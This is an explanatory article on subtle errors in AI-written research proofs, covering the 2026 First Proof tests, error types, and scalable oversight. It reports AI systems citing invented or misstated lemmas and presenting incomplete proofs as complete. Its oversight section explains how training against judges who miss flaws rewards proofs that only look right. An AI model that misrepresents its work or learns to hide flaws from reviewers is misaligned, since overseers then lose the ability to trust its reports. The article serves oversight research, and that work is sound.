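# Catching subtle errors in AI-written proofs that only a few specialists can see

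## Why are some errors in a proof visible only to specialists?

A mathematical proof derives a theorem from definitions, axioms and accepted results. In 2026, AI systems began to produce large numbers of research-level proofs, faster than qualified people can read them. Some of these proofs contain errors, including some that only a specialist in the same narrow field is likely to notice.

The question became practical within a few months. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, and that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the central conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found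 with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code for a checking program, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Much other AI mathematics is written in ordinary prose. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, about half were still unverified.

### What a written proof leaves out

A written proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose rather than computer code. It contains definitions, which fix what the words mean, and lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove the main one. It also cites theorems that other people have proved and leaves some steps to the reader.

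The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational takes only a few lines. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and therefore p is even. Write p = 2r. Then q² = 2r², so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption that p and q have no common factor. The proof uses two lemmas without proving them, namely that p is even if p² is even and that every fraction has a lowest form. Nobody minds, because anyone likely to read the proof can supply both.

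Research papers rely on the same habit for much larger steps. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that authors drop routine algebra and elementary deductions to keep a proof readable, and that these omissions can also hide flaws. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022), drawing on earlier work by Fallis, separates two reasons for a missing step: the author worked it out and judged that the intended audience would not need it, or the author never checked it. The two look the same on the page. Interviews with mathematicians suggest that even the steps nobody has checked are mostly harmless in published work. But that is presumably because human authors have a good sense of which steps would work, so it's not obvious that the same holds for proofs written by a language model.

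Some of the missing material may not be written down anywhere. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston recalled learning as a graduate student that people in a field freely quote results that may have no written source. Insiders also knew that certain published theorems were false or had incomplete proofs. So an outsider can look up a lemma, confirm that a proof quotes it accurately, and have no way of knowing that specialists stopped trusting it years ago.

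Thurston also described a 1980 workshop where he presented his work on three-dimensional spaces to several groups at once. Some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse. He was writing about geometry, and thought the documents might carry more of the knowledge in more algebraic fields. But Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a similar pattern in mathematics generally, where authors correct some mistakes in print but others are known only through the folklore of a subfield.

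### Misprints, gaps and errors

A misprint is a slip in the notation that doesn't affect the argument. For example, a proof might have (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b on one line but correctly use b² on the next.

A gap is a step, true or false, that the author asserts without adequate justification. Euclid left one in Book III of the *Elements*, where he shows that when two chords of a circle cross, the lengths of the two pieces have the same product for both chords. He proves this when both chords pass through the centre and when neither does, but not when only one does. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a project to formalize Euclid's proofs, supplied the missing case and marked 17 gaps of this sort in Book III, while noting that what counts as a gap is partly subjective.

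A repairable error is a false step that a competent reader can replace while keeping the plan of the proof. Suppose someone tries to prove that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together, adding 1, and claiming that the result is a new prime. This works for the first one, two, three, four and five primes, which give 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2311. The first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) give 30031, which is 59 × 509, so the claim is false. The proof can still be repaired, because the new number must have *some* prime factor, and that factor can't be on the list.

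A fatal error is a false or missing step that the argument needs to establish the theorem. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) gives an elementary example, in which a proof infers A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. This inference fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. A proof that depends on it does not establish the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

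These categories overlap, since a gap can be harmless or fatal depending on whether anyone can fill it. Graders therefore tend to use a scale. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical gap. Which errors are acceptable depends on the proof's purpose. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) observes that a minor error that is acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

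The size of a mistake on the page is a poor guide to its importance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, notes that a harmless typo and an important error can each involve only a couple of symbols. According to Liu, a sign error led to the withdrawal of three of OpenAI's October manuscripts within days. But a wrong sign can also be a misprint, and to tell the difference, the reader has to know what the formula should have been or work it out again.

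### What a specialist knows

A specialist works in a proof's narrow field and knows that field's definitions, results and usual mistakes. A generalist reviewer is a trained mathematician or technical reader from outside the field. Most mathematicians are specialists for a few papers and generalists for the rest. The specialist's main advantages are knowing the exact hypotheses of the cited results, having a sense of which step is the hard one, and knowing many counterexamples.

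Some errors are hard to see because a proof uses a theorem without meeting its hypotheses, and few readers know what those hypotheses are. Calculus students learn that a continuous function on an interval that includes its endpoints has a largest value. Without the endpoints this can fail, as it does for 1/x between 0 and 1, which grows without limit. Many people would catch a misuse of that theorem, but far fewer would catch the same misuse of a theorem from a specialist paper, where the crucial condition may appear among general assumptions many pages before the statement. In analytic number theory, a proof may combine dozens of lemmas, each valid only for a certain range of its parameters, and those ranges have to be compatible. *K2-Horizon* lists a lemma applied outside its hypotheses among the typical errors of research mathematics. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians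 struggle to foretell their own future*, written after the first of the 2026 First Proof tests of AI on unpublished lemmas, describes models citing a known result as if it were stronger than it is.

A reader who knows which step of a proof is hard can check that step more closely. For example, one theorem says that every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. It is easy to show that the number can be written this way, by splitting it into smaller factors until none can be split further. The hard part is showing that there is only one way, and the usual proof depends on the fact that a prime which divides a product must divide one of the factors. A number theorist goes straight to the place where this fact should appear. A reader who doesn't know the subject may read every line with equal attention and accept the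 word "clearly" at the one point that needed an argument. Klowden and Tao say that a good proof conveys, among other things, which parts do the "heavy lifting" and which are routine.

A reader who remembers the right counterexample can reject a proof before finding the bad line. For example, factorization is unique for the ordinary whole numbers but not for numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole. In this larger system, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. So if every line of a proof of unique factorization for the ordinary whole numbers would apply equally well to the larger system, the proof is wrong.

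Suspicion of this kind plays a part in *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), one researcher's account of working with an AI system on error bounds. The system once assumed that the second derivative of a function never changed sign, then derived a perfect bound that depended on an unstated assumption that the second derivative was constant. The first condition doesn't imply the second (the second derivative of x⁴ is 12x², which is never negative but isn't constant), yet the passage was convincing at first glance. Another time, the system gave a general theorem with a believable proof. The researcher thought the theorem was too good to be true, checked the proof carefully, and found that it used a plausible but false fact. Someone without a sense of what should be true in that area would have had less reason to check.

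Generalists have traditionally been able to rely on what Klowden and Tao call a "smell", which experienced mathematicians notice before they check any individual step. It has worked reasonably well on human authors, because people who lack the intuition to get a hard proof right also tend to make superficial mistakes. It is less reliable for AI-written proofs. Language models rarely make surface mistakes, according to *K2-Horizon*, so a paper can read well and still have a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, told Scientific American that some of the AI mistakes were ones that no human who understood the vocabulary would make. Specialists lose this cue too, but they can still use their knowledge of the field.

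### The oversight problem

The overseer who decides whether to accept an AI-written proof may be an editor, a mathematician who wants to build on the result, or the company training the system. This overseer may be unable to see what is wrong with the proof. A reader who relies on a flawed proof ends up with a false belief and may build further work on it. Accepting a flawed proof during training also changes the system that writes the next proof.

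In reinforcement learning, a system produces many attempts, a judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more common. The score is the procedure's only information about whether a proof is correct. Suppose the judge accepts a correct proof with probability *a* and a fatally flawed one with probability *b*. On average, a correct proof then scores *a* − *b* higher than a flawed one. When the judge can see the flaw, *b* is close to zero and correct proofs score higher. When the flaw lies outside the judge's knowledge, *b* is close to *a*, and a proof that merely looks right scores about as well as one that is right. On a problem the system can't solve, it can produce only flawed proofs, so anything that makes the flaw harder to see raises the reward, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

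*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows how human judgments can affect the training of a proof-writing model. Shao and colleagues first had mathematical experts score sample proofs of competition problems. They then trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof and predicts its score, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score and s′ the verifier's. Finally, they trained a second model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as its reward. If the experts give full marks to a proof with an error they cannot see, the verifier is rewarded for doing the same, and the proof-writing model can then get full marks for proofs with that kind of error. The method was meant to fix a problem with rewarding correct final answers, which also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach them. Shao and colleagues report that human labelling took longer as errors became subtler. In the last two rounds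 of training, an automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

Some direct evidence suggests that the incentive works as described, although it comes from older models and from outside mathematics. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied training on human approval in question answering and programming. After training, approval rose without a matching gain in correctness, and evaluators accepted substantially more wrong outputs. When the researchers optimized a model against a better reward, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem was what the judges rewarded rather than reinforcement learning itself.

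AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) emphasizes accurate training supervision for tasks too complex for people to verify directly. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks beyond the competence of any single expert, and checking a proof that combines several fields could easily be such a task. For AI-written proofs, scalable oversight means any arrangement that lets people with limited time, and often without the specialist's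 knowledge, judge the proofs accurately enough to rely on them or to train AI models on the verdicts. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### The available checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass the kernel, the program's small trusted core. Lean proofs usually build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

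In refereeing, an editor at an academic journal sends a submitted paper to one or more experts, the referees, who read it and advise whether to publish it.

An AI verifier is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a written proof and reports errors. In OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues built, one component searches the proof for possible errors, and another checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

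Expert routing means deciding which specialist should check a proof or part of one. Journal editors do this when they choose a referee, usually one paper at a time and from their own knowledge of the field.

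## What errors do specialists find in AI-written proofs, and how often?

The best evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which academic mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they haven't yet published, so the systems can't look them up. The project ran three tests in 2026 and graded the answers differently each time.

### February: ten questions and no grading scheme

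In the first test, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten questions from its authors' own research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and most were lemmas from larger works. The answers stayed encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions on any AI system. The organizers set no formal grading scheme. They noted that a question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert has to judge each answer.

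Mathematicians discussed the answers on a public message board instead. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but the organizers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI writes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

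Google DeepMind entered a research agent called Aletheia in FirstProof. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent and asked at least two academic mathematicians to check the answers to each problem. Both versions answered the same six problems and returned no solution to the other four.

In one of the answers to problem 7, Aletheia made a fatal error by using a result about the Euler characteristic without the finiteness assumptions it needs. For a shape built from finitely many cells, the Euler characteristic is the number of points minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, and so on. If a symmetry of the shape swaps all the cells in pairs, each of these numbers is even, so the Euler characteristic is even too. But a shape with infinitely many cells needs a different definition, and the pairing argument no longer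 works.

The experts disagreed about only one problem, number 8, which asks whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed. Three specialists in symplectic geometry, the problem's field, accepted Aletheia's proof before the deadline. A mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked more people. In the end, three of four specialists and two of three mathematicians from adjacent fields accepted the proof, while one from each group thought it was incomplete. The doubts were mainly about a step where the proof smooths the surface near its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along its edges.

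None of the seven experts identified an outright error. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics but differed over what counts as "publishable after minor revisions", the standard they had been applying. The 5–2 split therefore reflects how much detail experts demand before they call a proof correct more than whether they can see a gap.

### June: 39 refereed solutions

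The second test, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was much more formal. It used ten problems from mathematicians in different fields, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. In preliminary trials, several leading AI models had failed to solve any of the ten. The organizers then ran four systems themselves, with no human help during the run.

One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls AI models many times to produce and check an answer. Academic teams built all three: ProofCouncil at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot harness at UCLA, and Momus at Princeton. ProofCouncil returned nothing on problem 6 because of a technical failure, which left 39 solutions to grade.

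The organizers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and sent each solution to two or three of them. The grading was double blind, with random animal names in place of the names of the systems. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but had to make their own judgments. The editors then read their reports and settled on one of four verdicts:

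- **Essentially flawless:** any complaints are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that the writer could readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but there is a flaw in how the proof carries it out, and repairing it would take significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organizers told them to imagine that a mathematician with the relevant knowledge had fixed the error or gap. The revision was minor if the referee would trust the fix without reviewing it, and major if the referee would want to see it. A correct and comprehensible solution had to be graded minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

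The first two verdicts counted as passes. The results by system were:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (A) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot (B) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (C) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (D) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All systems | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed and 22 failed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus produced nine of the 22 failed solutions, and its developers reported technical faults that corrupted its run. Without Momus, 16 of 29 solutions passed.

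Some of the failures would not have misled anyone. According to the editors' summaries, five of the rejected submissions included an admission that the proof was incomplete, although one of them then continued as if it had a full solution. Of the other 34 submissions, 17 passed. None of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failures included such an admission. OpenAI supplied its prompt, which included an instruction not to return until it had a complete proof. This may have made an admission less likely, though five failures are too few to be sure.

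The error rate of one half can't be generalized to all AI-written proofs. Leading models had already failed on these problems, which pushes the rate up. The problems also had short known proofs, which probably pushes it down compared with open problems. And the solutions aren't independent, since ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, the model OpenAI entered directly.

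The referees seem to have agreed most of the time. In their summaries of the referee reports, the editors mention disagreement over the verdict for only two of the 39 solutions, and neither disagreement was about whether the solution should pass. On ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1, one referee recommended minor revisions and the other considered it essentially flawless. On its solution to problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

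The referees agreed more closely than in February, and the rule about fixes may have helped. Under that rule, they predict whether a colleague could repair the proof, which is a more definite question than whether a journal would publish it. But the summaries don't list every referee's recommendation, so there may have been other splits. The referees were also in the same building and could talk to each other. Most importantly, two specialists can agree because both missed the same error. Nobody had planted known errors in the solutions, so we can't tell from the test how many errors the referees missed.

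### October: a penalty for wrong answers

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five systems: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a new version of ProofCouncil, a harness from Anthropic called Siege, an academic harness called MerLean, and Humanize, which used Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). The benchmark had ten new problems, this time with proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

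First Proof (2026) said in its results announcement that it had introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. In June, there had been no penalty for a bad proof. Under the new rules, correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a wrong answer could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a system estimates that its proof is correct with probability *q*. Its expected score for submitting the proof is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is higher than the zero for a blank answer only if *q* is more than one half.

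With a pass mark of 0.5, ProofCouncil passed nine problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Of Siege and MerLean, one passed four and the other three. Humanize passed none, and the referees found major errors in everything it submitted. Siege declined problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, so at least three of the five answers it gave passed. For somebody who can't check the proofs, a system that declines some problems may be more useful than one that answers everything and gets the same number right.

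Jiang, Liang and colleagues warn against adding the June and October results together. The problems, the systems and the limits on proof length were all different. A June verdict of "minor revisions" could be entirely about missing citations, which were scored separately in October. The October penalty also gave systems a reason to hold back answers that they would have submitted in June.

Even comparing one system with its predecessor takes some care. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch. OpenAI's model went from five to seven. The claim implies that ProofCouncil answered seven correctly in June, but it had six passes and the technical failure on problem 6. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best June result as "six or seven".

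Fatal errors became rarer in the best systems, as far as two different tests can show, but the proofs were still hard to check. Referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

### Kinds of error

The June editors published a summary of what was wrong with each solution, so that batch is the best source on the errors. Each solution's label combines the problem's number with the system's letter from the table above, so 5C is ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 5.

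Finding some of the errors didn't require a specialist. A physics student might catch the one on the first page of 4D, which has two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes. Doubling every length multiplies the left side of each by 16 and the right side by 32, so neither inequality can hold at all sizes. In 1D and 8D, the system tried to prove that the answer was "no" when it was "yes". In 4B it proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question, and in 10B it didn't address the question at all.

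Errors in citing the literature are more worrying. By a count from the editors' summaries, a decisive step in nine of the 22 failed submissions relies on a source that doesn't establish it. These citations range from inventions to real theorems with one condition changed. The closer a citation is to a true result, the more a reader has to know to spot the error.

Problem 4 came from the mathematician Larry Guth. Submission 4C quotes a theorem that is essentially the statement the submission was supposed to prove, then deduces the answer from it in a few trivial steps. It attributes the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's own papers, but the paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed this, and a careful outsider could have too by looking for Proposition 9.1 in the paper.

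Problem 10 asks for a proof that certain algebras of operators are "properly proximal". Submission 10D invents an incorrect definition of this property, then follows a strategy unrelated to the real one. It cites a paper that appeared before anyone had defined the concept for algebras of this generality. An outsider would have a harder time catching this error, because readers don't usually check definitions. Someone who accepted the definition could verify every later line without learning anything about the problem.

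**Lemmas missing from the cited sources.** In Problem 3, some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each gets its own coin flip, which comes up heads with probability *p*. The total is the sum of the weights whose coins come up heads. The task is to find every *p* for which the total is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. Two equal weights rule out *p* = 0.6, because the total reaches 0.6 only if both coins come up heads, which happens with probability 0.36.

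The mathematicians who contributed the problem had proved that the inequality holds when *p* is at most 10⁻⁴⁶. It might hold for *p* up to 1/3, but they suspected that proving this could be about as hard as a conjecture open for almost 40 years. Submissions 3B and 3C are both attempted proofs for the whole range up to 1/3, and both rely on nearly the same two lemmas, which they attribute to published work. The referees reported that the lemmas don't appear to be in the cited sources. They constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas in 3B and pointed out that even a slightly weaker form of a lemma in 3C would imply a version of another open conjecture.

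A specialist who sees such a lemma presented as a known result has reason to stop reading at once, because people in the field would have heard of it if it were known. An outsider would have to search the cited papers and be confident that the lemma wasn't there under another name. Submission 3A, from ProofCouncil, passed with a weaker claim. It proved the inequality only for particular values of *p*, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and showed that it fails for all other values above 1/3 except 1.

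**The argument in 8A depends on a plausible equation that nobody has proved.** The equation is supposed to describe a nested family of objects called valuated matroids. The submission presents it as known and cites two works, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they spent a lot of time on how one might do it. An outsider who looked up the work that proves the special case would find a real theorem about the right objects and might well be satisfied, whereas a specialist in the area would know that the general case wasn't in the literature.

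The proofs in 2D and 5C both use a published theorem in too strong a form. In 2D, the system applied a recent theorem about paper Möbius bands, which bend without stretching, to a problem where the maps stretch and shrink lengths, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The much subtler error in 5C replaces "almost everywhere" with "everywhere" in a result from the literature. It is the only error in the batch that the editors described as "subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

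These errors tend to occur at the hardest point of a proof. The June referees repeatedly remarked that the AI solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the difficult ones. For example, Submission 9B, which passed, explains that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. Submission 8C covers easy material at length, but at the crucial step it gives a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cites important works that don't bear on the claim.

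An AI-written proof may dwell on the easy parts and hurry the hard one because the system can't do the hard one. But correct proofs can show the same pattern. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen (2026) complained that an OpenAI proof in his own area elaborated the standard set-up at length, then introduced its main new idea deep in the paper with no sign that it was important. Yuen wrote that this would normally make him suspicious, but this theorem also had a Lean proof. A hurried step is therefore worth checking if the reader knows it is the hard one, but the hurry isn't evidence that the step is wrong.

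### Everywhere and almost everywhere

Problem 5 concerns a random process whose state at any moment is a function on the interval from 0 to 1. One can picture the function as the shape of a string held at both ends, with random noise shaking every point and an extra push wherever the string is at height zero. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over shapes such that, if the initial shape has this distribution, so does the shape at every later time. The question was whether the process can have more than one invariant measure, and the answer is no.

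ChatGPT 5.5 Pro showed correctly that an invariant measure exists. The trouble came when it tried to show that there is only one. The argument is easiest to follow for a process that moves in steps. Let *P*(*x*, *A*) be the probability that a process now in state *x* will be in the set *A* after one step. A distribution *m* is invariant if, for every set *A*,

*m*(*A*) = ∫ *P*(*x*, *A*) *m*(d*x*).

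The right-hand side is the probability of being in *A* after one step if the starting state has distribution *m*. Now make two assumptions about *m*:

- *m* is **ergodic**. For any set *A*, the process spends a fraction *m*(*A*) of its time in *A* in the long run, from *m*-almost every starting state. "*m*-almost every" means that the exceptions form a set to which *m* gives probability zero.
- *P*(*x*, ·) is **absolutely continuous** with respect to *m*, for every *x*. This means that if *m*(*A*) = 0, then *P*(*x*, *A*) = 0, so the process can't jump into a set that *m* considers impossible.

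Let *ν* be any invariant distribution. If *m*(*A*) = 0, then *P*(*x*, *A*) = 0 for every *x*, and therefore

*ν*(*A*) = ∫ *P*(*x*, *A*) *ν*(d*x*) = 0.

So *ν* gives probability zero to every set that *m* does, including the set of starting states from which the long-run fraction of time in *A* differs from *m*(*A*). A process started from *ν* therefore spends a long-run fraction *m*(*A*) of its time in *A*, with probability 1. But since *ν* is invariant, this process is in *A* with probability *ν*(*A*) at every step, so on average it spends a fraction *ν*(*A*) of its time there. Hence *ν*(*A*) = *m*(*A*) for every *A*, so *ν* and *m* are the same distribution, and there is only one invariant measure.

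Now suppose that absolute continuity holds only for *m*-almost every *x*. Then there may be a set *N* of exceptional states, with *m*(*N*) = 0, from which the process can jump into sets of *m*-measure zero. The integral above no longer has to be zero, because *ν* may give *N* positive probability. A second invariant measure can even be concentrated entirely on *N*.

A process with two states, 0 and 1, is enough to show this. Suppose it never moves, so that it stays at 0 if it starts at 0 and stays at 1 if it starts at 1. Let *m* give probability 1 to state 0. Then:

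1. *m* is invariant, because a process that starts at 0 is always at 0. It is also ergodic, because such a process spends all of its time at 0, as *m* predicts.
2. From state 0, the process can't reach any set that *m* considers impossible. State 0 has *m*-probability 1, so absolute continuity holds for *m*-almost every state.
3. From state 1, the process is certain to be at 1 after one step, although *m* gives state 1 probability zero. So absolute continuity fails at this one state.
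4. The distribution that gives probability 1 to state 1 is invariant too.

So there are at least two invariant measures, and mixing them in any proportion gives more. The uniqueness argument fails because of a single state that has measure zero under *m*.

The same process also shows why *m* has to be ergodic. If *m* gives each state probability one half, absolute continuity holds at both states, but a process that starts at 0 spends all its time there rather than half. Again, the process has more than one invariant measure.

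In 5C, the argument uses the resolvent, an average of the transition probabilities over all later times that gives less weight to the distant future. Any distribution invariant for the process is also invariant for this average, so the reasoning is the same. According to the referee whom the editors quote, the system cited a result about the resolvent as giving absolute continuity everywhere, but the result gives it only almost everywhere. All three referees recommended rejection.

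For this equation, most of the difficulty is in getting from "almost every *x*" to "every *x*". If *m*(*A*) = 0, the definition of an invariant measure implies that *P*(*x*, *A*) = 0 for *m*-almost every *x*, since otherwise the integral would be positive. If *P*(*x*, *A*) also varied continuously with *x*, and *m* gave some probability to every region of the space, however small, then *P*(*x*, *A*) would have to be zero everywhere, because continuity would make it positive on a whole region around any exception. (The two-state process fails the second condition, because *m* gives no probability to state 1.) Specialists call the continuity the strong Feller property. Before the test, the contributors had filed a statement that the extra push at zero is too irregular for the classical methods, and that earlier work on the equation had described the strong Feller property as seemingly out of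 reach.

Someone who knew this would be surprised to see a citation used to close the gap. Other readers had some help, since the submission calls absolute continuity at every point the "key point". But they would still have had to find the cited theorem and notice the missing qualification.

ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem, 5A, includes the kind of work missing from 5C. Its main lemma controls the irregular push using a recent technique called stochastic sewing. From this, the system derived absolute continuity of the transition probabilities with respect to a known Gaussian distribution, and then uniqueness. The referees rated 5A essentially flawless and noted that an intermediate result was somewhat stronger than the one in the human solution. 5C's conclusion was therefore true, and a better argument could establish the kind of statement wrongly cited in 5C. A reader who judged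 5C only by whether its claims seemed true would have had no reason to reject it.

### An error that wasn't there

Reviewers can also report errors in correct proofs. Around the beginning of August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The repository released with them contained Lean formalizations, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The result that Yuen wrote about concerns games in which a judge sends questions to two players, who can't communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. OpenAI's model proved that if the players can't win one game with certainty, their chance of winning all of *n* simultaneous games shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.

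Part of the proof picks games one at a time. Let *D* be the set of games picked so far, and suppose the players have won all of them. The proof uses the condition that the average probability of *losing* a remaining game is still greater than some number *δ*. At least one remaining game must then have a probability of loss above *δ*, so adding it to *D* multiplies the probability of winning every game in *D* by less than 1 − *δ*. If *δ* is 0.1 and this works 50 times, the probability of winning all 50 games is below 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent.

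An early audit concluded that the condition was the wrong way round. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the auditors' version of the formula referred to the probability of *winning* a remaining game. The argument does fail with that change, because players who are certain to win every game would satisfy the condition, yet their chance of winning all the games wouldn't shrink.

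But the manuscript's formula was correct. It had a bar over the symbol for winning, which makes it the symbol for losing, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The auditors, Sienicki and Sienicki, withdrew the objection in a revised version and recorded no confirmed defect in the argument they had examined. In October, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026) cited OpenAI's theorem as an established result. Jain's proof of a stronger bound also relies on the probability of losing the remaining games.

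The objection to the altered formula was sound, so a second reader working from the same extracted text would probably have confirmed it. Checking the typeset page settled the matter. Reported errors therefore need to be checked before they are counted. Across 18 documents about individual chapters of OpenAI's release, the audit found no confirmed substantive error in a main result, although one reviewer could not regard the analytic work in chapter 8 as fully checked.

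## How often do reviewers outside the field miss such errors?

Measuring how many errors reviewers miss requires texts whose errors are already known. The best-known experiments of this kind used undergraduate proofs and medical papers. None tested mathematicians on research-level proofs from outside their field, so they don't directly measure how often a generalist reviewer misses an error that a specialist would catch. *QEDBench* (2026) is closer to research level, with upper-undergraduate to early graduate proofs, but it measures how well AI judges grade them.

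### Students and mathematicians reading short proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight undergraduates in an introductory proofs course to judge four arguments for the theorem that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. Earlier students on the course had written the arguments for a take-home test. Only one of the four proves the theorem.

Another argument begins by assuming that *n*² is a multiple of 3. The next line states that *n* = 3*m*, which is what it has to prove, and the argument then calculates that *n*² = (3*m*)² = 3(3*m*²). Apart from a slip at the end, it argues for the converse, that *n*² is a multiple of 3 whenever *n* is. At first, only two of the eight students saw that it failed, and four accepted it, including one who said she could "see it better than the rest". Most of the errors that students reported were local,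 such as a misused symbol, whereas this argument fails because it assumes its conclusion.

On first reading, 46% of the students' 32 verdicts were right, 25% were wrong, and the rest were "unsure". By the end of the interviews, 81% were right. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions and encouraged the students to keep thinking without telling them which arguments were proofs, and stopped accepting "unsure" in the final round. Wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six, so most of the net gain came from students no longer answering "unsure". Rereading and good questions probably helped, but the interviewer knew where the errors were, and the overseer of an AI-written proof usually can't ask someone who does.

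Mathematicians do much better on proofs of this kind. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave the same four arguments to eight mathematicians at a regional university in the United States. He then gave them up to four harder arguments, with a limit of 45 minutes. All the arguments were in number theory, and none of the eight did research in that field, although it played a significant role in the work of three.

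All eight rejected the argument for the converse. They also rejected a harder argument in which Weber had planted an error. This argument was meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, but it relies on the false claim that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. For example, 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3.

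This result is encouraging, but the error was easy to find by testing cases. Someone who tries 5, 9 and 13 will find the counterexample in under a minute. By contrast, the false claim that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a prime holds in the first five cases and fails in the sixth. In research mathematics, working out a single case can take days.

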